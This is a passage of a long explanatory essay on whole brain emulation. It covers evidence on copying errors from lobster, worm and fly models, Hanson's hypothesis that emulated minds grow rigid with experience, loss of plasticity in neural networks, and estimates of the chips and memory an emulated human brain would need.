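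A living brain also compensates for a drug. Over weeks of treatment, neurons change the number of their receptors, and when treatment stops, the body clears the drug. A copying error in an emulation would not wear off, and the emulation would compensate for it only if its builders had included the right homeostatic rules, which are among the least certain parts of the model.

Drugs have a further problem as evidence about update rules. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibition between neurons within minutes, which changes the forward dynamics. The memory loss they cause may simply follow from that change, in which case it is weak evidence of how sensitive the rules themselves are.

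Unlike a doctor, the builders of an emulation could try to correct an error by adjusting a parameter, then return to a saved copy and try again if the change didn't work. They would still need some way to tell that the emulation was wrong.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

The best-known evidence that brains tolerate variation comes from a small cluster of neurons in the lobster's stomach. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order. To find out how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a model with three neurons and seven synapses. They made five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to almost strong enough to control the receiving cell. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

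About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then applied a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst, fell within the range found in the animals. The 452,516 circuits that passed, 2.2 per cent of the total, varied widely. One pair had almost the same rhythm, although every strength compared differed at least threefold. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the tested range. The seventh, between the LP and PY cell types, had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

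The later paper *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* also reports wide variety, in a set of simpler model circuits. Their rhythms were closely similar, yet seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 per cent of their permitted values. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues challenge Prinz and colleagues' conclusion and ask whether a database of simulations is the right tool for finding out how real circuits are built.

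The result is only partly encouraging for emulation. Many combinations of settings worked, but nearly 98 per cent failed the strict test, with cells that fell silent, fired without pause or burst in the wrong order. The successful circuits work because their parts suit each other, with a strong synapse in one place making up for a weak one elsewhere. A lobster arrives at a good combination through growth and self-correction, but a builder who estimates each property separately, with separate errors, has no guarantee of finding one. The study also can't show what a 5 per cent error would do, because the strengths it tested were spaced about a factor of three apart.

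It also matters which properties are copied wrongly. The title of a later study on a version of the same circuit gives its finding: *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. Intrinsic conductances depend on the ion channels that make a neuron more or less excitable. If human brains are similar, this is a problem for anyone working from electron microscope images, which reveal much more about synapses than about ion channels.

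One possible failure in a cortex is a seizure. Cortical neurons normally fire irregularly because excitation and inhibition roughly balance. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that the loss of normal activity patterns is associated with epilepsy and ion channel diseases. An emulation with slightly too little inhibition everywhere might therefore have seizures, but no one knows how large an error would cause one in a whole simulated brain.

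I expect general abilities to survive copying errors much better than individual memories. Any of those 452,516 circuits would do for the lobster, because its stomach needs only the rhythm. A person also needs particular memories. A woman's memory of her childhood phone number is one pattern among many that could store a memory equally well, so copying errors could leave her with the wrong number even if she could still remember phone numbers just as well as before.

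### What the animal models have shown

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, joins a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it reproduces some basic sensing and the worm's zigzag crawl. The simulation's synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, although real worms can learn to seek out a smell they associate with food.

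BAAIWorm doesn't copy an individual worm either. No one could have made such a copy from the 1986 diagram, because its makers pieced it together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. Later diagrams come from single worms and show that even genetically identical animals differ in some of their synapses.

A map of the wiring also isn't enough to fully predict how a brain's activity changes over time. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated worm neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often didn't follow the routes that the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse.

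The fruit fly provides a better test of how crude a model can be. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from an adult fly's brain. All were point neurons with the same membrane properties, and none fired until stimulated. Each spike shifted the voltage of the next cell in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. They took every constant from earlier work except the size of the shift caused by a single synapse.

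When researchers activated the simulated sugar sensors, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the neuron fired in only one run out of 100.

They also compared the model with living flies, using light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron in turn. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect also made the fly extend it. Across all their experiments, 91 per cent of 164 predictions matched the results. The figure without the 106-type screen is 84 per cent, which is the better guide to the model's accuracy because always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87 per cent in the screen.

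This is good evidence that rough forward dynamics can be enough for a simple reflex if the wiring is right. The model did badly with inhibitory neurons, because inhibition can't do much in a simulated brain where nothing fires at rest. It also made a wrong prediction about a neuron that probably works by releasing neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

But the model has no long-term update rules. Its wiring came from one female fly, while the experiments used other flies, so the agreement between model and experiment reflects what flies have in common. Nobody has tested whether the model preserved anything specific to that one fly.

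Eon Systems built its virtual fly around that brain model. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company connected the model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and a published virtual body with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses only a handful, and they steer separate controllers that had already learned to imitate a walking fly. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affects movements, such as the speed of a turn. The visual input hardly affects what the virtual fly does.

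Eon Systems says that its virtual fly largely lacks learning, plasticity and internal states such as hunger, and that the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour. This is much more modest than the claim that a fly has been uploaded. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised the company not to claim an upload without very strong evidence. The virtual fly isn't a copy of an individual in any useful sense, since its brain and body come from different animals and engineers devised the rules that connect them.

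The worm-brained fly explains why Eon's lifelike video persuaded so few neuroscientists. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) randomly connected 148 sensors in a virtual fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate artificial network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The virtual fly walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired network would have worked just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

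This objection is much weaker against the original fly brain model, which had no trained network to compensate for its errors and made predictions about particular neurons that could have turned out false.

In mice, simulation is still at the level of brain regions. The Allen Institute cites, as an example, a model of 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex, about 0.3 per cent of the 70 million it counts in the whole brain. Researchers can use such a model to test whether simulated cells respond to images as real ones do, but not whether a copied mouse would remember a maze or be as anxious as the original.

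None of these projects has tested the update rules. The animal models give some support to the idea that minds tolerate errors in their forward dynamics, but they provide almost no evidence about how well an emulation would keep working over a year.

### Checking a copy when the original is gone

Scanning destroys the brain, so testers can't give the person and the copy the same tasks afterward and look for differences. They have to collect data on the original beforehand. For a person, that would mean interviews, skill tests, home videos and perhaps recordings of brain activity.

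Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even at low speed. The most complete recordings cover about 80 per cent of the neurons in larval zebrafish and about half in the worm. These recordings last minutes or hours and are mostly too slow to detect single spikes. In humans, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings, from extremely small parts of the brain.

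Better recordings wouldn't guarantee an accurate copy either. The lobster simulations show that very different circuits can produce almost the same activity, so a model can match its recordings and still have the wrong parameters. Two models that match the same recordings might behave differently only after a hormone rises or a month of learning. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* worries that researchers will keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fits the data very well, and then have no idea what is missing. The best protection is to interfere with the brain and the model in the same way and compare the results, as Shiu and colleagues did when they silenced single types of neuron, but nobody could do this throughout a living human brain.

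Brain activity is so hard to predict that even an excellent emulation would soon diverge from its original. Testers therefore couldn't compare the two moment by moment and would have to use the vaguer standard of what the original might have done. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial networks that learned from recordings of 284 worms and could then predict a worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds. Those networks weren't emulations, though, and had no data on what the worm was sensing.

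Some faults would be easy to find anyway. Questions about the copy's childhood would test how well the scan had captured old memories. Someone could test the update rules by teaching the copy a list of words and asking for them the next day and the next month. A slow change in temperament would be the hardest fault to catch. It might take years to appear, and by then nobody could say how the original would have changed, because people grow more anxious or more set in their ways even without copying errors. A faster emulation would get through those years sooner, within the limits of its hardware.

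Animal experiments could avoid part of the problem. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggests teaching a worm where to forage, scanning it, and checking whether the copy remembers. With mice, researchers could compare a group of emulations with a group of living littermates over several months. Because they would be comparing groups, they wouldn't need to know how any one mouse would have turned out. If the emulated mice became more fearful on average than the littermates, something in the rules would be wrong.

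The same discussion proposes practising on organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown from cells in a laboratory. Researchers can record an organoid's activity while it is alive, then slice and scan it and check whether their model reproduces what they recorded. This would test the method on human neurons. But an organoid has no behaviour, and nobody knows what it would mean for its character to change.

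### As good as someone with a fever

An emulation may not need to be perfect. A small error in the model's physics might act like a small change in the brain's temperature or chemistry, and people can function through many such changes. An emulation that worked only as well as a slightly feverish or drunk person would still be a major achievement, and it could do useful work.

For short jobs this seems right to me. If an operator restored the copy every morning, as Shulman proposed for fatigue, errors in the update rules would have at most a day to build up. The copy might be a little slow or odd, but it would start each day no worse than the first, and its employer could check its work as they would any other employee's.

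The comparison with a fever fails for an emulation that has to live on and remember, because a fever passes but a faulty update rule acts for as long as the copy runs. Someone who hoped to survive as an upload, or a government that wanted a trusted adviser for twenty years, would need rules accurate enough to work for decades. No one has yet demonstrated rules accurate enough to emulate a worm over its two-week life.

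## Would an emulated mind grow inflexible with experience?

Even an accurate copy whose update rules never drifted might become less useful as it learned. Robin Hanson thinks it would. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he restates his hypothesis that a system which adapts to one set of circumstances becomes more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this tendency in human and animal brains, software, product designs, species and individual cells. If he is right about brains, an emulation would eventually become inflexible even though none of its cells had aged.

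Hanson explains this with the distinction between architecture and content. New content must fit the existing architecture, so anyone who later changes the architecture must also change whatever relies on it. This takes more work as the content and the architecture grow. Suppose a tennis player has used the same grip for twenty years. Her serve, footwork and timing all fit that grip, so if she changes it, they will get worse for a while. A beginner can learn the new grip without undoing anything.

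### A century in a month

In his *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses the hypothesis to estimate how long an emulation's career would last. He explained the numbers on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast. A typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed, if the hardware allowed it, and the economy would double roughly every month. The emulation would experience about a century in that month. It would then have to retire because its mind would be too fragile to compete with younger workers.

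The century is approximate. At 1,000 times human speed, a month is 1,000 subjective months, or about 83 years. A day is about 2.7 years, and a fifty-year career would take 18 days.

According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson expects employers to copy workers at about their peak, around a subjective age of 50. An emulation that could no longer earn enough to cover its running costs might be erased or put into storage. If it had savings, it could retire and run very slowly. If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, a subjective year costs the same at any speed, but running slowly spreads that cost over a longer period, giving the emulation's investments more time to grow.

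An old emulation could lose its job while still doing it well, if a younger copy were even slightly better value. An employer who replaces an experienced human worker has to find and train someone new, which protects many older people from losing their jobs over small declines in ability. Emulations would not have this protection, because a younger copy might already be in storage.

### Does old software become less flexible?

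The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected to Hanson's hypothesis in 2015. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* he points out that some of the most heavily modified software has become more flexible with age. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of Linux to run Unix on PCs with a 386 processor. More than 14,000 programmers have since contributed over 20 million lines of code, and Linux now runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android. Programmers have patched Apache, a widely used web server, so often that its name is a pun on "patchy".

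Lemire agrees that programs stop working if nobody maintains them, because the systems around them change, but Hanson's claim implies that the maintenance itself does damage. Lemire thinks programmers avoid such damage mainly by dividing software into modules. If a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, which may be only a few thousand lines long, and a programmer can fix it without touching anything else. Programmers also run tests to catch changes that break something, and replace old components with better ones.

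Lemire thinks brains do much the same. A stroke can blind someone without affecting their ability to walk, which suggests that the brain has modules too. He once taught himself a way to check whether a number is divisible by 7, then learned a better method while teaching his son, and he can now barely remember the old one.

Hanson replies that systems like Linux grew old and large because their core architecture suited a stable problem, so programmers could keep it and go on adding to it. When a new environment needs a different architecture, programmers mostly have to start again. He thinks this is probably why some companies have replaced Oracle's database with newer ones. Lemire blames some of these fresh starts on young programmers, who find writing code more fun than reading it, but Hanson thinks fresh starts happen far too often for that to be the reason.

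Hanson's reply is reasonable, but it makes his hypothesis hard to test. If an old system is still flexible, he can say that nobody needed to change its core, and if people abandon it, he can say that somebody did. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to identify the core in advance. Lemire proposes a more direct test. If modifying software damages it, Linux should have aged faster than programs people rarely change, but he believes the opposite has happened.

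A commenter on Overcoming Bias points out that an architecture can fail without having lost any flexibility, because the world has changed and it was never suited to the new conditions. If a new kind of work doesn't suit the human brain, every emulation will be bad at it, however young. An older emulation will lose its job to a younger one only if experience has made it less adaptable.

Lemire's examples are also less reassuring about brains than about software. Programmers deliberately keep modules separate, whereas the brain stores many memories in overlapping sets of synapses, and nobody tests it after each lesson to check whether the new learning has disrupted the old.

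Later that year Lemire moved some way towards Hanson's view. In *The courage to face what we do not understand* (2015) he describes "cognitive rigidity", which he thinks could affect artificial intelligences as well as people. Someone who has programmed in Java for five years has every incentive to ignore new languages, because in Java she has a big advantage over beginners. Another fifteen years of Java would hardly improve her work. A machine that had trained at one task for many years could get stuck similarly, with any small change making it perform worse. Lemire doesn't think this is unavoidable, and it is partly a matter of incentives, since the Java programmer may be able to learn a new language but have no good reason to.

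### What happens to people

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to think quickly and solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, accumulated knowledge. In 2015 Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine published a study of how both change with age, using online tests that nearly 50,000 people had taken. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences gives the ages at which people did best.

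| Ability | Age at peak |
|---|---|
| Speed of processing information | 18 or 19 |
| Short-term memory | About 25, with a decline from about 35 |
| Judging other people's emotions | 40s or 50s |
| Vocabulary | Late 60s or early 70s |

The study compared people of different ages, who also grew up at different times. In older test data, vocabulary peaked in the late 40s, and Hartshorne and Germine think better education and more jobs that involve reading may explain the difference.

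Studies that follow the same people as they age also find that abilities peak at different times. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts the peak for executive function, which includes planning and self-control, at 22, for memory of events at 28, and for working memory at 34. All three fall steeply after about 75. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* combines data on 14,389 adults from three long-running studies. Abilities other than memory began to fall in the early 30s, but memory did not clearly decline until after 50. Individuals differed widely from these averages.

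Overall performance seems to peak later. Anderson (2025), in *Late in middle age?*, reports a study that combined intelligence with personality, judgement and other traits, and put the peak in the late 50s to early 60s. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy*, the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski drew their data from ten published studies and weighted each trait. Different weights would move the peak, so the study only modestly supports Hanson's guess that emulations would be most productive at around 50.

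Knowledge makes up for lost speed in many jobs. *Inside the Minds of Older Workers*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, gives pharmacists as an example and air traffic controllers as an exception. Air traffic control demands so much fluid intelligence that American controllers must retire at 56.

Hanson's hypothesis is about how well people adapt to something new, which none of this quite tests. The closest evidence concerns interference between old and new learning, as when someone who has just changed their bank card PIN keeps typing the old one. *Prediction in the Aging Brain* reviews evidence that older adults have more trouble with this kind of interference, and that slower thinking does not fully explain it. They also find it harder to learn new associations, although their existing knowledge holds up or even improves. These findings are roughly what Hanson would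 predict.

### Do older people just know more?

*Recognition memory across the lifespan* summarises a simpler explanation for the decline, from the psychologist Timothy Salthouse. He argues that mental operations slow down from the twenties onwards, and that this slowing is the main cause of the other losses. Someone who takes longer to understand each sentence in a conversation, for instance, has less time to think about what it implies.

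In *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014), Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues argue that older people do worse on many tests because they have more memories to search. In their computer simulations of learning, the models' performance changed with experience much as adults' performance changes with age.

One common test asks people to memorise pairs of unrelated words, such as "teapot" and "glacier". A young person has to learn that the words go together, but an older person also has to overcome much more experience of the words occurring apart. Ramscar told Medical Xpress (2014) that old people's brains don't get weak and that they "simply know more".

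If this is right, an emulation would slow down as it learned, even on perfect hardware. Lemire anticipates a similar argument and points out that Google's search engine doesn't slow drastically as the web grows. A program can find any item in a sorted list of a thousand in about 10 steps, and in a sorted list of a million in about 20. But this method requires a sorted list, whereas a brain retrieves memories by association, and associations can compete with each other.

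Experiments on reaction time don't clearly favour either Salthouse or Ramscar. Researchers often analyse them with a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. In this model, people can be slow because they gather evidence slowly, set a high threshold, or need more time for things outside the decision, such as moving a hand.

*Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* applied this model to adults aged 18 to 36 and 64 to 75, who judged whether strings of letters were words. In that experiment, the older group set higher thresholds and needed 53 milliseconds more for the steps outside the decision. They gathered evidence just as quickly as the younger group, which is a problem for Salthouse's theory. But people with larger vocabularies gathered it faster, and one might expect the opposite if knowing more words slows the search.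 This isn't decisive against Ramscar, because people who know many rare words may also know the common ones better.

*Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* found a similar pattern across 18 tasks, in people up to the start of old age. Much of the slowing was in carrying out movements. An emulation with a simulated body could probably avoid that slowing, but it would keep the habit of being careful.

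### Experience or damage?

Human data can't easily separate experience from ageing because people acquire both at the same rate. Suppose a person's score on some test falls by *a* points a year because of changes in brain tissue, and by *b* points a year because of accumulated experience. After *t* years the score has fallen by

(a + b)t.

Comparing people of different ages shows only the combined effect of cell ageing and experience on mental flexibility. An emulation whose model leaves out cell ageing would lose flexibility only through experience. If experience has almost no effect, the emulation could work for many subjective centuries. If experience causes most of the decline, the emulation will become inflexible at roughly the same subjective age as a human.

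There is good evidence that *a* is substantial. *Increased variability in reaction time is associated with amyloid beta pathology* studied people aged about 70 who were all born in the same week. Those with signs of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, had less consistent reaction times, although they had lived just as long as the others. The steep decline after 75 also looks like damage, since people don't suddenly start gaining experience faster at that age.

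Commenters on Overcoming Bias made this case against Hanson. One pointed out that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, even though their tasks never change, and saw no reason to think the brain's decline has an entirely different cause. The reply in Hanson's defence was that it is far from obvious that cell ageing explains all of the human decline.

Commenters in the same discussion debated the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific ideas win only when their opponents die. One thought that biological ageing couldn't explain such stubbornness, because fluid intelligence falls by only about 5 IQ points per decade. Another answered that leading scientists may be only 10 or 15 points ahead of ordinary researchers, so a decline of that size is serious. Older scientists' knowledge is also mostly about the old theory, which gives them a reason to defend it. But this reason depends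 on experience and incentives, so it would apply to an emulated scientist too.

Damage probably causes most of the decline in old age, but the evidence doesn't rule out a smaller effect of experience. Even a small effect could matter to emulations, because they could live much longer than people and would compete with younger copies of themselves.

An emulation would allow a direct test. Its operators could run it for forty subjective years, which would take about 15 days at Hanson's speed, then give it and a copy saved at the start the same new skill to learn. They would first have to be sure that the update rules had been copied correctly, because an error there could look like rigidity.

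### Networks that stop learning

Artificial neural networks have no tissue to decay, so if they become worse at learning, something about how they learn must be the cause. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the network's errors. Researchers have known since around 2000 that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn, and they now call this loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, because a network can remember its old tasks well and still be unable to learn a new one.

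Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed how badly networks trained with the standard methods of the time could lose their ability to learn. They gave image-recognition networks a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling apart a new pair of categories, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't become harder on average. The networks got up to 88 per cent of test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, and some did worse.

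Another of their experiments closely resembles Hanson's contest between old and young workers. A network learned to recognise five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. Experience helped at first, but after 40 categories it began to reduce accuracy. By the end, the experienced network was 5 per cent less accurate than the new one.

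The third experiment used a simulated ant-shaped robot that was learning to walk. When Dohare and colleagues changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot adapted worse and worse. Even when the floor stayed the same, its walking improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

Many units in these networks had become almost inactive, and others had become too similar to each other. Dohare and colleagues therefore tried resetting a few of the least-used units to random values during training. In the network with 100 categories, they reset about one unit in the final layer every 200 updates, and the network kept its ability to learn throughout. They concluded that loss of plasticity is not an inherent property of artificial neural networks.

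These results support part of Hanson's hypothesis. Long adaptation did make the networks harder to readapt, which counts against an Overcoming Bias commenter's claim that deep networks don't rot. But they don't fit Hanson's mechanism very well, because the problem was in the weights, which are closer to content than to architecture, and Dohare and colleagues fixed it without redesigning the network.

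### Later work on causes and cures

One possible cause is that weights grow during training. If each step changes a weight by 0.01, a weight of 1 changes by 1 per cent, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1 per cent. The same learning rule therefore has less effect as the weights grow. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that keeping the effective step size from shrinking too far reduces the loss of plasticity. Raising it again can restore many of the conditions that help a network learn early in training.

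Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, suspected that the usual experiments exaggerate how much networks lose their ability to learn, because they switch tasks abruptly, while change in real life is often gradual. The word "sick", for example, has come to mean "cool" while keeping its older meaning. When they blended each task into the next in small stages, networks kept their ability to learn for longer. They argue that after a small change, the best settings for the new task are close to the old ones, so the network can follow them, but after a sudden change it may get stuck with poor settings.

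This is good news for Hanson's emulations. He says today's economy doubles about every 15 years and theirs would double every month. But a month would feel like 83 years to them, so their economy would seem to them to grow more than five times as slowly as ours does to us. Economic growth is only a rough guide to how fast jobs change, and an emulation could still be moved abruptly from one job to another, but it might have what feels like decades to get used to most new technology.

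Larger networks also last longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of eight sizes on a repeating cycle of eight languages. After each cycle they made a copy of the model, measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, and threw the copy away. Every model eventually became slower to learn. The point at which this began followed the formula

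T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights, leaving aside those that represent the vocabulary, and T is the number of blocks of training, each of 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A model ten times larger therefore lasts about seven times longer. The largest had 314 million weights, which is small for a language model. The effect was also slight enough that differences between the languages often hid it.

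Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that three smaller models lost plasticity even when the mixture of languages never changed, so abrupt changes can't be the whole explanation. Large weights and inactive units can't be the whole explanation either. One model began to learn more slowly while its weights were shrinking on average. The model with the most severe loss kept getting worse in the later cycles, even though its share of inactive units wasn't growing.

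Putting the brain's synapse count into this formula would be a mistake, because brains learn by different rules. People go on learning for decades, so evolution has presumably solved most of the problem. The constant turnover of dendritic spines may help, as random resets do in artificial networks. This is speculation, but if builders left out spine turnover because they thought it was only wear and repair, they might create a mind that became rigid sooner than a human one.

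### Going back to a younger copy

If an emulation became rigid, its operators could remedy this without knowing the cause. As with fatigue, they could go back to an earlier copy, saved while the mind was still flexible. Karl Hallowell suggested something similar in a comment on a 2012 Overcoming Bias post. He said that to turn a racing car into a truck, one could first return it to the standard model and then adapt that.

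As Dohare and colleagues explain, when AI developers want to add a lot of new data to a network, the most common approach is to discard it and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. *FIRE* (2026) describes methods that only partly reset a network, moving its weights to a state between their current values and a fresh start. Going back further makes the network more flexible but destroys more of what it has learned. Nobody knows whether a brain would survive a partial reset. If a memory is a pattern across many synapses, a state halfway between a person's brain at 45 and at 70 might scramble the memories from both ages.

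A full restart is safer, but it could erase decades of learning instead of a day's. Suppose an emulated engineer is saved at a subjective age of 45, just after she finishes training, and works until she is 70. At Hanson's speed, those 25 years take about nine days. If her employer then restores the saved copy, the 45-year-old can do the original job immediately, but she won't know the colleagues who joined after the save or remember which of her later designs failed.

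If the job has changed, she will need retraining. Two subjective years of it would take about 18 hours of clock time. The employer could train one copy and then duplicate it, so a thousand copies would require less than one subjective day of training per worker. Restarting makes sense if the younger copy can catch up and learn the new work in less time than the older one would need just to learn the new work.

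This is also why Hanson's emulations would have to retire. The saved copies that make a restart possible would also be the younger workers who replace the older emulations.

The older engineer doesn't have to be deleted. She could retire, running at a slow speed, and answer her younger self's questions, though she could pass on what she knew only as fast as the two of them could talk. According to Reason, Hanson thinks deleting a copy made a few hours earlier would usually be a rather small loss. Deleting 25 years of someone's life would be a greater one. A restart would not do much for a person who had uploaded in order to survive, since the younger copy would have none of those years.

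Operators also can't restore an emulation to a state earlier than the original scan. If technicians scan a woman at seventy, their youngest copy of her will be seventy, with a lifetime of habits.

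## How expensive and how slow would an emulated brain be?

To fit a 25-year career into nine days, a computer would have to run a brain at Hanson's figure of 1,000 times human speed. The best-documented simulation of a human-sized network of neurons was about 100,000 times slower than that. It ran at roughly a hundredth of human speed, and its neurons were much simpler than an emulation's would probably have to be.

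### How much calculation a brain needs

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The number an emulated brain needs depends mainly on the model's level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for a human brain running at human speed. AI Impacts (2015) lists the figures for the three levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered most plausible.

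| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Compartments with ion channels | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ |

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In theory that is enough for level 4, but level 5 would take nearly 6,000 such machines and level 6 nearly six million.

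Zanichelli and colleagues work through two more recent cases. The simpler one uses point neurons, and every spike that reaches a synapse produces a current pulse of fixed shape. The "moderately complex" one divides each neuron into five compartments, models the ion channels in each, and includes short-term plasticity at the synapses.

The moderately complex case needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 1/700 of the 2008 figure for level 5. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a multi-compartment model needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much calculation as a single-compartment model, which implies thousands of compartments per neuron rather than five.

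Both 2025 cases leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term update rules, and without those rules the emulations they describe are frozen. On these estimates, one modern graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, could simulate the brain of a worm or a fly. A mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of these chips, and a human brain a very large one. Fitting the model to biological data first would take additional computation, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much.

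### From operations to chips

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how many chips and dollars the moderately complex case would require. The memo has not been peer reviewed. Its writer worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, which wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed arithmetic. The figures are useful but need checking.

The calculation starts with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, simulated in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per simulated second. Each step takes about 8 operations per synapse and about 345 per neuron.

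Synapses: 170 × 10¹² × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Neurons: 86 × 10⁹ × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Synapses therefore account for 98 per cent of the computation. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform 67 trillion ordinary operations per second, so a naive emulation would need about 209,000 of them. Nvidia's chips are much faster at multiplying large tables of numbers, as AI models require, but an emulation can't use the circuits that do this because the brain's wiring is sparse and irregular. Zanichelli and colleagues compared their estimate with xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, but that figure includes the circuits an emulation can't use.

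Even 209,000 chips would be too few for a program that updated every synapse at every step. It would have to fetch 16 bytes for each synapse 10,000 times a second, or 27 billion gigabytes a second in total. This requirement raises the memo's estimate to between 400,000 and a million chips.

Most of that computation would be wasted, because cortical neurons fire between one and five times a second, and nothing happens at a given synapse in more than 99.9 per cent of steps. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one go how the synapse has changed since the last spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so a synapse that receives one spike a second would need about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

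The neurons still need updating at every step, because their voltages change all the time. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula that fits this arrangement:

operations per second = aN/dt + bFNp

Here N is the number of neurons, dt the length of a step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron, while a and b are the amounts of computation needed to update one neuron and deliver one spike. With the memo's numbers, the first term is 3 × 10¹⁷ and the second is 1.7 × 10¹⁶. The total is about 44 times smaller than before. Delivering spikes between thousands of chips would offset some of this reduction, so the memo's estimate of the real reduction is between 10 and 50 times.

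Treating the neurons in the same event-driven way would not help. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so updating it at every spike takes no less computation than updating it at every step.

After this saving, neurons make up about 95 per cent of the calculation, so the total depends heavily on the number of compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say that highly detailed models might need hundreds. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, the first term would grow a hundredfold to 3 × 10¹⁹, more than the naive estimate for the whole brain. The saving holds only if a handful of compartments is enough, which nobody has shown.

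An emulation that can learn needs the update rules as well. Most of them describe slow changes, so a computer can apply them less often, and the memo allows for a doubling of the calculation. Storing numbers in 16 bits, where 32 is usual, makes the chips about twice as fast and roughly cancels this out. The calculation alone would then need around 10,000 chips. (The appendix says 5,000, but it appears to count the gain from 16-bit numbers twice.)

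### Memory is the bottleneck

A synapse has to be stored even when it is inactive. Each synapse, with its learning variables, takes about 32 bytes at full precision, which adds up to 5.4 petabytes (5.4 million gigabytes) for the whole brain. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

According to the memo's main text, an emulation must hold 3 to 5 petabytes. Even 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips, but the memo's final estimate is 20,000. Two reductions in the appendix explain most of the gap. The table below shows them in chips and in dollars, at the memo's rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

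| What the model stores | Memory (petabytes) | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, full precision | 5.4 | 68,000 | $136,000 |
| Every synapse, mostly in 16 bits | 3.5 | 44,000 | $88,000 |
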